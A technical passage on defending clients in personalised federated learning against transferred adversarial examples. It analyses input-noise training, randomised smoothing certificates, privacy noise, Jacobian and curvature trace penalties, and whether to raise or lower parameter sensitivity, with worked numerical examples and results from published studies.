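The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Noise therefore flattens the score about 25 times more strongly around an example classified with 50% confidence than around one classified with 99% confidence. Modern networks fit most of their training images with high confidence, so small noise may leave the score quite steep around many of them.

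Bishop's equivalence assumes small noise, a flexible network and a large data set. A client with 50 images falls far short of the last condition, so the formula is at best approximate there. Because the penalty is explicit, a client can also minimise it directly instead of adding noise, which is the idea behind trace penalties. Noise and an explicit penalty can also be combined. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (Rifai, Glorot and colleagues, 2011) examines noise combined with an already regularised objective.

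Noise training can weaken transferred attacks by shrinking the victim's input gradient. If it halves that gradient while the alignment stays the same, the first-order gain of every other client's attack also halves. But the alignment may change. If all clients follow the same training procedure, the malicious client also trains with noise, which makes its loss smoother and probably less dependent on its particular images. A less variable surrogate usually produces attacks that transfer better. Noise could therefore shrink the victim's gradient but also increase the alignment, and only a transfer table for the noise-trained federation can show which effect is larger.

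### Why an attack of similar size does more damage

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 has a typical Euclidean length of 0.05 × √3072, or about 2.8. This is longer than any attack within the usual budget of 8/255 per value, which has a length of at most about 1.7. Yet a network that classifies noisy images correctly may still misclassify nearly every attacked one.

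Noise changes the loss much less than an attack of the same length because its direction is random. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one, including the gradient, so nearly all of the noise has little effect on the loss. To first order, the noise changes the loss by g · ξ, which has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖g‖₂, here 0.05‖g‖₂. An attack of length 2.8 along the gradient changes it by 2.8‖g‖₂, about 55 times that standard deviation. The ratio is the square root of the number of input values, so it grows with the size of the image.

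Even a short attack lies outside the range of inputs that noise training covers. A step of 0.5 along the gradient is less than a fifth as long as the noise, but it raises the loss by ten standard deviations of the noise's first-order effect. A normal variable exceeds its mean by that much about once in 10²³ draws. For noise to typically have as large an effect as an attack of length 1.7, a client would need σ = 1.7. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so noise that strong would make any picture unrecognisable.

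So the network's protection comes indirectly, from the flattening, rather than from seeing examples of attacks. The flattening is weighted by only σ²/2, which is 0.00125 for σ = 0.05. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that earlier researchers had suggested Gaussian noise as a supplement to adversarial training or a replacement for it. Replacement looks doubtful for budgets like 8/255, given the dimensional argument.

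Noise at prediction time does not cancel an attack either, because the victim draws it independently of the attacker's change δ. The noise's first-order effect averages to zero, while the attack's, g · δ, remains. Noise can help only through the shape of the decision regions. If an adversarial example sits in a small pocket of the wrong class, most noisy copies of it land outside the pocket, and a vote over their predictions recovers the right answer. An attacker who knows about the vote can look for a larger pocket by averaging gradients over the noise.

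### Randomised smoothing

There is a limit to how far such an attacker can get, and *randomised smoothing* makes it precise. Start with any classifier f and define a new one, the smoothed classifier, whose answer at x is the class that f returns most often on x + ξ. Let p_A be the probability of that class under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to x shorter than

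R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

in Euclidean norm can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. If only a lower bound on p_A is known, one can use 1 − p_A as an upper bound for p_B, and the formula becomes R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and a top-class probability of at least 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

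The proof finds the worst classifier compatible with the known probabilities. Shifting the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the top class to at least 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses most from the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For this classifier, the top class keeps the probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which is therefore a lower bound for all the others. In the example, a shift of 0.2 lowers this probability from 90% to about 68%, and a shift of 0.32 lowers it to 50%, where the vote may change. The proof requires no assumptions about the network, and the bound is tight, so nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

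The smoothed classifier's guarantee does not depend on who computed the change to the input or on which model they used, so it holds against a fellow client with perfectly aligned gradients and even against a white-box attacker. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a client that trains with noise and then classifies each clean input once has no such guarantee.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the client estimates it by sampling. *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Alfarra, Pérez et al., 2022) used 100 noisy copies to pick the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, with a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong. That many copies is feasible for testing a model in advance, but hardly feasible for every message on a phone. Using fewer copies gives a smaller radius or a less reliable one.

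The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, the radius therefore can't exceed 0.95, while an attack that changes each value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255, the usual limit, can reach a length of 1.7. The radius of 0.32 from the example covers every attack of up to about 1.5/255 per value, less than a fifth of that limit. Larger attacks may still fail, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

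A classifier that has never seen noisy images works poorly as a base for smoothing, so noise training and smoothing are normally used together. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes later developments, including training the base classifier on adversarial examples crafted against the smoothed one, which improves the results. Another approach removes noise before classification. The method in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from an image of pure noise and guides it towards the input with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, then classifies the result. A federation could in principle give all its clients one such denoiser, but every prediction would then require running a second and often larger network.

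### Certified radii in federated training

Alfarra and colleagues tested whether federated training helps or harms these certificates. They divided CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at random among the clients and trained a ResNet18, a mid-sized image network, for 45 rounds with two passes through the local data per round. They measured *certified accuracy* at radius R, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least R, and estimated it on 500 images per client. They tested noise on pixel values, with σ of 0.12 or 0.5, as well as rotations and translations. For rotations, they added noise to the angle, and the certificate covers a range of angles.

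With four clients, each had enough data to train an accurate and robust model alone. With 10 or 20 clients, federated averaging did better than local training, and Alfarra and colleagues reported a robustness gain of over 20% in the experiments with rotations. Local training also produced a wider gap between the best and worst clients, even though all clients had the same kind of data.

Fine-tuning the global model on local data changed little when the federated rounds had already used noise. In a second experiment, ten clients trained the shared model without noise, and each added noise only when personalising it. Personalisation raised certified accuracy for pixel changes, rotations and translations at both noise levels. When σ was small, the personalised models clearly beat models that the clients had trained alone with noise from the start. When σ was large, the two were about equal with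 ten clients, but the personalised models did better with 100 clients, when each client had less data. A hospital whose partners refuse to train with noise can therefore still gain some robustness by adding noise when it personalises the shared model.

The last experiment varied the degree of personalisation. Each client minimised a weighted sum of its own loss, with weight λ, and the squared distance of its model from the average model, with weight 1 − λ. A smaller λ therefore keeps the clients' models closer together, the opposite of its effect in Ditto. Of the values tested (0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1), 0.1 gave the best certificates for rotations and translations on CIFAR-10, and almost any value improved on the single global model. The best value varied for pixel noise and for MNIST.

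This result is in tension with the findings on transfer. Models close to the global one had larger certified radii, but similarity between clients' models also gives a malicious client a better surrogate. The surrogate's quality makes no difference to perturbations within the certified radius, but a better surrogate helps the attacker beyond it, where many of the perturbations allowed by budgets like 8/255 fall.

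Alfarra and colleagues never attacked one client with another client's examples, and they gave all clients data from the same distribution. They defend this even split as the most favourable case for local training, which would, if anything, understate the advantage of federation. That is reasonable for their comparison with local training, but it doesn't apply to personalised federations with non-IID data, which they left to later work. In those federations averaging itself can do harm, as it did to the single FedAvg model on clients with two classes each.

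### Input noise and privacy noise

Many federations already add Gaussian noise for another purpose, and an operator could easily mistake that for protection against adversarial examples. *Differential privacy* limits what an observer can learn about any single training record from the information a client releases. In the standard Gaussian mechanism, which *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out for the federated case, the client computes what it wants to send, f(D), from its data D and releases

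f(D) + noise with standard deviation σΔ

where Δ, the sensitivity, is the largest amount by which exchanging one record could change f(D). In DP-SGD, the common private version of stochastic gradient descent, the noise goes into the gradients during training.

Privacy noise protects training data from someone who reads the updates. It is added to gradients, parameters or other released quantities, and its size depends on the influence of one record. Noise against adversarial examples is added to the input to protect predictions from someone who sends inputs, and its size depends on how much disturbance the classifier can tolerate. The symbol ε stands for the privacy loss in work on privacy and for the attacker's budget in work on adversarial examples.

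A federation can tolerate a lot of privacy noise. *Representation-Aligned Multi-Scale Personalization for Federated Learning* (2026) tests noise on prototypes, vectors that summarise each class and that the clients share. With σ equal to half of a prototype's length, the effect on CIFAR-100 accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.04 percentage points to a loss of 3.36, depending on the setting. These accuracies were measured on unaltered images, so they don't show whether the noise protects against attacks.

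The mathematics of randomised smoothing and differential privacy does overlap. The first guarantee for randomised smoothing used inequalities developed for differential privacy, treating an image's pixels as the private records. Cohen and colleagues later derived the tight radius without those inequalities. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats DP-SGD noise in training and Gaussian noise on the test input as one random procedure, so one analysis can cover tampering with both the training data and the input. Its inference-time guarantee also requires noise on the input.

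### Choosing σ

Too little noise has almost no effect. The flattening term grows with the square of σ, so it is 25 times weaker at σ = 0.01 than at σ = 0.05, and the largest possible certified radius at σ = 0.01 is 0.038. Clean accuracy, input gradients and attack transfer rates barely change. Too much noise removes the details that separate similar classes, so the training loss on noisy inputs stays high and clean accuracy falls. The second-order formula also no longer describes what the network learns.

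Cohen and colleagues measured the trade-off for smoothed classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They chose the best σ for each radius. Accuracies are in per cent.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at the radii for which this σ was best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 37 at radius 1.0 and 19 at radius 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 12 at radius 3.0 |

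Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by 23 percentage points. It provides certificates at a radius of 3.0, but only for one image in eight. An attacker could reach a radius of 1.0 by changing just 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the scale from 0 to 255.

These values do not apply directly to CIFAR-10. Large images can tolerate more noise per pixel than small ones because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so a network can average over them. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, so noise with σ = 0.5 does more harm to it than to a full-size photograph.

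Clients in the same federation may also need different values of σ. If one hospital's scanner produces pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.25 and another's 0.1, noise with σ = 0.05 is a fifth of the signal's variation for the first and half for the second. Lowering σ for the low-contrast client would preserve its accuracy but weaken its protection, since the attacker's perturbation budget stays the same.

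Clients with little data are more likely to overfit, and noise counteracts this. Bishop treats noise as a way of trading variance between training runs for bias, and he cites experiments in which it improved accuracy on new data. But learning to recognise a class through noise also takes more examples, so whether a small client should use more noise or less depends on its data. The client can hardly find out alone. If a client with 50 images sets aside ten to compare noise levels, an accuracy of 80% on those ten has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, far more than the likely difference in accuracy between σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.1.

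It is sensible to tune one moderate σ for the shared rounds on the pooled results of many clients, and to let clients with enough data adjust it when they personalise. A further test by Alfarra and colleagues offers some support for this. Clients trained the shared model with one kind of random image distortion and personalised it with another, and the second phase still improved certified accuracy. The operator should then check each client individually, in case the noise has ruined a small client's model.

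*Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (2026) gives every client its own learned noise. Ten clients with very uneven data jointly train BERT, a language model, while each keeps a private generator that adds noise to the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent words. The generator learns to raise the loss on local data. Unlike with Gaussian noise, the first-order effect on the loss therefore does not average out, and the method is a form of adversarial training. The evaluation reports average and worst-client test accuracy, so "robustness" here refers to uneven data, not to attacks from other clients.

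## Penalising sensitivity to inputs with a trace term

Input noise penalises the curvature of the loss only indirectly. A client can also add an explicit penalty to its training loss:

training loss = L(x, y) + λ · R(x)

Here R(x) measures how sensitive the model is to changes in x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Fan and Chen call the second part of their defence "input-scaled trace regularization", which could refer to several matrices and several kinds of scaling, so the formulas below are general forms and may differ from theirs.

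### Gradient, Jacobian and curvature penalties

Let z be the vector of scores that the network computes, one per class, before it turns them into probabilities p. The *Jacobian* J is the matrix of derivatives of these scores with respect to the input, with one row per class and one column per input value. There are three common choices for R(x):

- the squared length of the input gradient, ‖g‖² = Σ_i (∂L/∂x_i)²
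- the trace of JᵀJ, which equals the sum of the squares of all entries of J
- the trace of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input

With the cross-entropy loss, J links all three. If y is the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, then

g = Jᵀ(p − y) and H = JᵀSJ + Σ_c (p_c − y_c) ∇²z_c

where S is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ. Many image networks use ReLU activations, which pass positive signals on and replace negative ones with zero. The scores of such a network are piecewise linear in the input. Inside each linear piece their second derivatives are zero, so H = JᵀSJ.

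A model with two inputs and two classes might have J = [[3, 1], [−1, 1]], where the first class is correct. Changing the constant terms in the scores can make the model more or less confident without changing J.

| Probability of the correct class | ‖g‖² | tr(H) | tr(JᵀJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.16 | 1.44 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 0.0016 | 0.16 | 12 |

As confidence rises from 90% to 99%, the gradient penalty falls by a factor of 100 and the curvature penalty by a factor of nine, while the Jacobian penalty stays the same. Only the Jacobian penalty therefore stays at full strength on images the network classifies confidently. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) compares penalties on the derivatives of the scores and of the probabilities, using 2,000 training images of handwritten digits, and finds that penalising the derivatives of the scores works somewhat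 better. This may be because the derivatives of the probabilities also shrink as confidence rises.

The Jacobian penalty also penalises some harmless sensitivity. In the example, the second input raises both scores equally and so can't change the prediction, yet it contributes 2 of the 12. The cross-Lipschitz penalty avoids this by using differences between classes, but it needs a term for every pair of classes, as *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) points out. With 100 classes, that means 4,950 terms instead of 100 gradients.

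### What each penalty bounds

The input-gradient penalty lowers the first-order bound on how much an attack can increase the loss, which is ε‖g‖₂ under an L2 budget and ε‖g‖₁ under an L∞ budget. Demontis, Melis and colleagues likewise conclude that shrinking the gradient through regularisation may make a model more robust. Because the penalty acts on ‖g‖₂, it controls the L∞ bound less tightly. For an input with d values, ‖g‖₁ can be as large as √d · ‖g‖₂, and √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

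The Jacobian gives a bound on the scores instead of the loss. To first order, the gap between any two scores changes by at most

√2 · ε · √tr(JᵀJ)

and the prediction stays the same as long as the correct class leads by more than this. In the example, the bound is 4.9ε. At 90% confidence the correct class leads by 2.2, so the bound rules out a change of class for any ε below 0.45. The actual boundary is 0.55 away.

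If H has no negative eigenvalues, the second-order part of the damage, ½δᵀHδ, is at most ½ε² tr(H). If H has negative eigenvalues, they can cancel positive ones in the trace. For example, H = diag(10, −10) has trace zero, yet an attack of size ε along the first coordinate causes second-order damage of 5ε². Penalising tr(H²), the sum of the squared eigenvalues, would prevent this cancellation. The cancellation doesn't occur inside one linear piece of a ReLU network, because JᵀSJ has no negative eigenvalues.

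*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) uses curvature to bound the length of the shortest successful attack from above and below. Its analysis of a two-layer network shows that the input curvature depends directly on the second derivative of the activation function. An operator can therefore lower curvature by choosing an activation with a small second derivative, without adding a penalty term.

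All these bounds describe the model close to x and can fail badly further away. Suppose a two-class model has a score of 10 in favour of the correct class, and the score falls by 40 for every unit of distance in the worst direction. The model is so confident that the loss gradient with respect to the input has a length of only 0.0018. For an attack of length 0.5, the first-order formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.0009, and the second-order term adds only 0.009. But the score actually falls to −10, so the prediction flips and the loss rises to about 10. The slope of the score correctly predicts the flip, since the attack lowers the score by 40 × 0.5 = 20, twice the lead of 10.

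The slope of the score can also mislead, because it changes from one linear piece of the network to the next. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) notes this limit of its own method. The method's local expansion describes a single piece near the input, but PGD can follow the loss into other pieces. If the piece around each training image is much smaller than the attacker's budget, making it flat gives little protection.

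### Estimating a trace with random vectors

For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries. A client can estimate its trace without forming the matrix. It draws a random vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability and computes

vᵀAv = Σ_i A_ii v_i² + Σ_(i≠j) A_ij v_i v_j

for the matrix A in question. Each v_i² is 1, so the first sum is exactly the trace. The products v_i v_j in the second sum average to zero, because the signs are independent.

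For A = [[2, 1], [1, 3]], the vector (1, 1) gives 2 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 7, and (1, −1) gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. The other two sign combinations give the same two values. The mean is 5, the true trace (2 + 3), but any single draw is 2 too high or 2 too low. This error comes entirely from the off-diagonal entries, so every draw would be exact for a diagonal matrix.

For the Jacobian penalty, the client applies the estimate to JJᵀ, which has the same trace as JᵀJ but only one row per class. Then vᵀJJᵀv = ‖Jᵀv‖², and one backward pass computes Jᵀv, because it is the gradient of v · z with respect to the input. For the curvature penalty, the client computes g, differentiates v · g with respect to x to get Hv, and multiplies by vᵀ to get vᵀHv.

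Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, use random vectors of length 1 instead of vectors with ±1 entries, and multiply the result by the number of classes, C. One printed version of their estimate omits the C, though their algorithm includes it. Using that version with ten classes would make the penalty ten times too weak. They prove that the variance of one estimate, divided by the square of its mean, is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2). For ten classes, the relative error is therefore at most 122% for one image and about 12% for a batch of 100. A client that can fit only ten images in a batch has a relative error of up to 39% per step, though these errors partly average out over many steps. In their tests on handwritten digits, one random vector per image gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation.

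### Passes and memory on a client device

The penalty is a function of derivatives, and the client has to differentiate it again to update the parameters. The last backward pass therefore also runs through the earlier ones and is longer than an ordinary one.

| Training method | Backward passes per batch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with or without input noise | 1 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 2 |
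| Jacobian penalty, one random vector | 2 |
| Jacobian penalty, exact, C classes | C + 1 |
| Curvature trace, one random vector | 3 |
| Adversarial training with ten-step PGD | 11 |

Measured training times are lower than these counts might suggest. Hoffman and colleagues found that the Jacobian penalty with one random vector multiplied training time by about 1.3 for a small digit network and by about 2 for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports that explicitly regularising curvature through the input Hessian H often takes four times as much computation as ordinary training.

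Memory may be the tighter limit on a phone. The client has to keep the intermediate values of the first backward pass until the last pass has used them, which roughly doubles the memory for intermediate values under the gradient and Jacobian penalties. The curvature penalty needs even more. Halving the batch size frees the memory but makes the trace estimate noisier. The messages to the server stay the same size.

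### From double backpropagation to recent work

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced the input-gradient penalty in 1991, under the name *double backpropagation*, to improve accuracy on new data. In 2014 Gu and Rigazio proposed penalising the Jacobian as a defence against adversarial examples. They thought penalising the whole network's Jacobian would take too much computation, so they penalised each layer's separately. According to Hoffman and colleagues, this restricts the network more than necessary, and later researchers reported that it lowered clean accuracy and added little robustness.

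Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested double backpropagation against transferred attacks. They trained small image networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters in many typefaces, and attacked each model with FGSM examples crafted on every other model. The networks penalised with double backpropagation resisted examples from the other models well. Networks trained on FGSM examples sometimes did slightly better against perturbations up to the size used in their training, but the penalised networks generally did better against larger ones. On the house numbers, networks with both defences were the most robust against white-box attacks and examples crafted on the other kinds of model.

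This is useful evidence about defending the victim's model, but FGSM is a weak, single-step attack, and the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to white-box versions of it. If every client in a federation applies the penalty, the attacker's surrogate is also a penalised model, and examples crafted on such models fooled all the other networks, whatever their defence.

Hoffman and colleagues measured the effect on clean accuracy in more detail. These are their results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with accuracies in per cent. The last column gives √tr(JᵀJ) on the test images after training on the full dataset.

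| Regularisation | 10 images per class | 30 images per class | All 50,000 images | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 26.6 | 76.8 | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 20.5 | 26.6 | 77.8 | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 24.4 | 31.4 | 80.7 | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 23.7 | 30.0 | 75.4 | 4.0 |
| All three | 26.1 | 33.4 | 78.6 | 5.2 |

Weight decay penalises large parameters, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. With the full dataset, the Jacobian penalty lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. With only 10 or 30 images per class, it raises accuracy by about three points, which is encouraging for clients with little data. Dropout raises accuracy but makes the network more sensitive to its input, so an operator can't judge sensitivity from clean accuracy.

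The penalty reduced the norm by a factor of 29, but robustness grew much less. By varying the penalty's weight, Hoffman and colleagues could typically double the distance an attack needs without losing much clean accuracy. They report that the penalty alone outperformed adversarial training on handwritten digits, but the comparison favours the penalty because their adversarial training used single-step changes of at most 0.01 per pixel (about 2.5/255), while the PGD attack in the test could change each pixel by up to 32/255. On CIFAR-10, combining the two defences gave mixed results against PGD.

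In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved around the data. They then penalised curvature directly and reported robustness on par with adversarial training. If adversarial training works largely by reducing curvature, adding a curvature penalty should help less when a client already has enough compute for adversarial training.

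Several recent papers aim for the same flattening without the extra computation that second derivatives require. The Householder method uses a low-rank local expansion of the network to penalise changes in the prediction, and each gradient computation takes one forward and one backward pass. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution* instead relies on ordinary stochastic gradient descent with large step sizes, which as a side effect limits curvature in the parameters and, through a bound, in the input. It aims to stabilise explanations of predictions, so its results don't measure how often attacks change the predicted class.

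*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) examines the learning rate as a defence. Its experiments fixed the surrogate's learning rate at 0.1 and varied the victim's, estimating input curvature on 100 CIFAR-10 images and gradient alignment on all 10,000 test images. Changing the victim's learning rate altered its curvature, and the median cosine between the two models' gradients eventually approached zero. A federation can't rely on this effect, because its clients usually share one learning rate and the attacker's surrogate would change along with the victim. Comparisons of a federation with and without a trace penalty should still keep the learning rate fixed, since a change in it could account for part of the difference.

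### Why use the penalty together with noise

For the squared-error loss and small noise, input noise already penalises a trace, so adding an explicit penalty is largely redundant. Hoffman and colleagues weight the penalty as (λ/2) tr(JᵀJ), which matches noise with σ² = λ. Their λ of 0.01 therefore corresponds to σ = 0.1 on their CIFAR-10 input scale of −1 to 1, or σ = 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1.

With cross-entropy, input noise flattens the model less as the model becomes more confident. For a two-class model at 99% confidence, the effect is only about a hundredth as strong as that of a Jacobian penalty with λ = σ². This is probably the best reason to combine noise with a penalty, but it applies only to the Jacobian form, because the gradient and curvature penalties also weaken as confidence rises.

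The explicit penalty also gives a clearer training signal than input noise. For a two-class model at 90% confidence whose score has a slope of 10, noise with σ = 0.05 adds an average of 0.011 to the loss, but its first-order effect makes the loss vary between draws with a standard deviation of 0.05, more than four times the average increase. With σ = 0.01, the standard deviation is 22 times the average increase. A trace estimate with one random ±1 vector contains no first-order effect, and its standard deviation is at most about 1.4 times the trace if H has no negative eigenvalues. The input-gradient penalty needs no random vector. A client that uses noise can remove the first-order variation by applying each draw as both ξ and −ξ, but this requires a second pass over the batch.

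Another advantage of the trace term is that strength and distance can be controlled separately. Raising σ strengthens the flattening but degrades the training images, whereas raising λ strengthens it without changing the images.

Adding noise takes much less computation than the trace penalty, and it depends on the loss over a wider region around each input. A noisy image probably lies in a different linear piece of the network from the original, and the average loss over noisy images includes higher-order terms that the local penalty omits. A client can combine the two methods by computing the penalty at the noisy input. Their effects overlap, so the client should tune the noise level σ and the penalty weight λ jointly, because values that work well separately may flatten the model too much together.

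### Signs that the penalty has failed

If λ is too large, the model underfits. Accuracy falls on both training and test images, and the training loss, excluding the penalty term, stays high. The right λ varies a lot between datasets. Hoffman and colleagues used 0.01 for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but between 0.0001 and 0.001 for ImageNet.

A model can also reduce the penalty without becoming harder to attack. The earlier model, with a score of 10 and a slope of 40, has a decision boundary 0.25 away. If training halves all the scores, the score becomes 5 and the slope 20. The Jacobian penalty falls to a quarter of its previous value and the cross-entropy loss rises by less than 0.01, but the boundary is still 0.25 away.

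The input-gradient penalty instead favours larger scores. Doubling the scores makes the model so confident that its input gradient falls from 0.0018 to less than a millionth, again with the boundary in the same place. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw vanishing gradients in networks trained with another defence, defensive distillation. FGSM computed on those networks often left the image unchanged, so they looked robust until examples from other models fooled them. The gradient-penalised networks that Ross and Doshi-Velez trained didn't show this problem.

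An operator can detect either kind of rescaling by dividing each test image's lead in score by the slope of that lead. The result is 0.25 in all three versions of the example, which shows that the boundary hasn't moved. The ratio is still a local estimate and can't replace testing the model with an attack.

Differences between clients' data also make it hard to choose one λ for all of them. Suppose the two hospitals from the earlier example, whose pixel values have standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.1, each divide by their own standard deviation before training. A change of 0.03 per pixel then reaches the first hospital's network as 0.12 and the second's as 0.3. If both networks have the same Jacobian norm in the rescaled units, the second hospital's scores can change 2.5 times as much under the same attack. Computing the penalty with respect to the original pixels corrects this, but it makes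 the penalty larger for the second hospital. Its images differ less from one another, so its network needs slopes about 2.5 times as steep to separate the classes, and squaring them makes the penalty about six times as large. A single λ can therefore give both hospitals similar protection or a similar loss of accuracy, but not both.

Scaling the penalty by the input is one possible response. A general form that would fit the name of Fan and Chen's term is

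Σ_i x_i² H_ii

which multiplies each diagonal entry of H by the square of the corresponding input value. It equals the curvature penalty that results from noise proportional to each pixel's value. If a hospital multiplies all its pixels by a constant, the derivatives shrink to match and the sum stays the same, so hospitals whose images differ only in such a factor could share one λ. The weakness of this form is that pixels with value zero contribute nothing, although an attacker may change them by the full ε. In a scan with a large black background, that could leave much of the image unprotected.

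Ross and Doshi-Velez chose λ by a simple rule that each client with enough validation data could adopt. They considered only values of λ that kept accuracy on clean validation images to at least 97% of its normal level, and chose the one with the highest accuracy on transferred examples. In a federation, those examples should come from other clients' models trained with the same penalty, because examples from an undefended surrogate would make the defence look better than it is.

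## Parameter sensitivity: whether to lower it or raise it

Input noise and trace penalties make a model react less to changes in its input. The last part of Fan and Chen's defence concerns changes to the model's parameters. Their abstract lists "parameter sensitivity maximization", which is surprising because robustness methods that act on the parameters usually try to make the model less sensitive to them.

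The abstract doesn't define the quantity, specify the parameters or give a reason for maximising it. The phrase could even refer to one of the usual methods, which also include a maximisation step. They look for the parameter change that raises the loss most, then train the model to withstand it. Read literally, though, the phrase means that clients deliberately make their models more sensitive. The case for doing this depends on how strongly the parameters affect the input gradient, because the attacker computes that gradient.

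### What the term could measure

Let e be a small change to the parameters w. In general, a parameter-sensitivity term can measure:

- the *sharpness* of the loss, which is the largest value of L(w + e) − L(w) for any e of length at most ρ
- the change in the model's outputs, which *Elastic Aggregation for Federated Optimization* (2023) uses to decide how to combine the clients' parameters
- the change in the input gradient, g(w + e) − g(w)

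A client adds the chosen quantity, weighted by β, to its training loss to lower sensitivity, or subtracts it to raise sensitivity.

These quantities need not change together. In a two-class linear model, changing the constant term in the score can change the loss greatly without changing the direction of the input gradient. A term that increases sharpness may therefore have no effect on how well attacks transfer.

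All three also depend on how the network is scaled. In a tiny network whose score is a·b·x, with a = b = 1, raising b by 0.01 raises the score by 0.01x. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, every input gets the same score as before, but raising b by 0.01 now raises it by 0.1x. Training that maximises sensitivity could therefore increase it just by rescaling the layers, without changing any prediction or input gradient. Measuring e relative to the size of each layer's parameters prevents this.

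### The argument for raising it

Suppose the attacker's parameters differ from the victim's by a gap Δ. To first order, the attacker's input gradient is

g_a ≈ g_v + MΔ

where M is the matrix of derivatives of the input gradient with respect to the parameters. If M is larger, the same gap shifts the gradient further, so the attacker's gradient is a worse guide to the victim's.

In an invented example with two input values, the victim's gradient is (1, 0.2) and the shift is (−0.5, 0.9). The attacker's gradient is then (0.5, 1.1), and its cosine with the victim's gradient is 0.58. If the model were half as sensitive, the shift would be (−0.25, 0.45), the attacker's gradient would be (0.75, 0.65) and the cosine would be 0.87. Under an L2 budget, the transferred attack achieves 58% of the white-box gain with the more sensitive model and 87% with the less sensitive one.

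The direction of the shift matters as much as its size. A shift of (0.5, 0.1) is parallel to the victim's gradient, so the cosine stays at 1. Xiong and colleagues' bound on the difference between two clients' losses has a similar limitation. Raising the loss's sensitivity to the parameters loosens the bound, which allows the losses to differ more but does not guarantee that they will.

The formula also implies that the term should cover only the clients' private parameters, since only these contribute to MΔ. Making shared layers more sensitive would not separate the clients' gradients, because the gap in those layers is zero.

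Shared layers can make two clients' input gradients nearly parallel even when their heads are very different. Suppose the heads produce gradients of (1, 1) and (1, −1) with respect to two features, so that the gradients are at right angles. If the shared layers make the first feature ten times as responsive to the input as the second, the input gradients could be (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. Raising the sensitivity of the heads would achieve little in such a network.

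The gap may also shrink as sensitivity rises. A client that has to raise a score by 2 to fit its own data must change the parameter by 1 if the score rises by 2 per unit of parameter change, but only by 0.5 if it rises by 4. Doubling the sensitivity then halves the gap, and the two effects cancel.

### An attacker who uses the shared model

The argument also assumes that the malicious client computes its attack on its own personalised model. Under Ditto or plain fine-tuning, the client has the global model too, which may be a better surrogate.

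To see why, let c be the global model's input gradient, with length 1, and suppose that each client's personalisation adds a private component of length d. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so assume that the private components are orthogonal to c and to one another. The gains below are first-order increases in the victim's loss, in multiples of an L2 budget ε.

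| Length d of the private part | Cosine between two clients | Attack from attacker's own model | Attack from global model | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 2.24 |

Higher sensitivity weakens the attack from the attacker's own model but has no effect on the attack from the global model. The private part of the attacker's model points the attack in a direction that is useless against the victim, and using the global model removes that part. The private part of the victim's model increases the damage a white-box attacker can do. If someone extracts the victim's model from a phone app, the client with d = 2 is more than twice as exposed as it would be without the defence.

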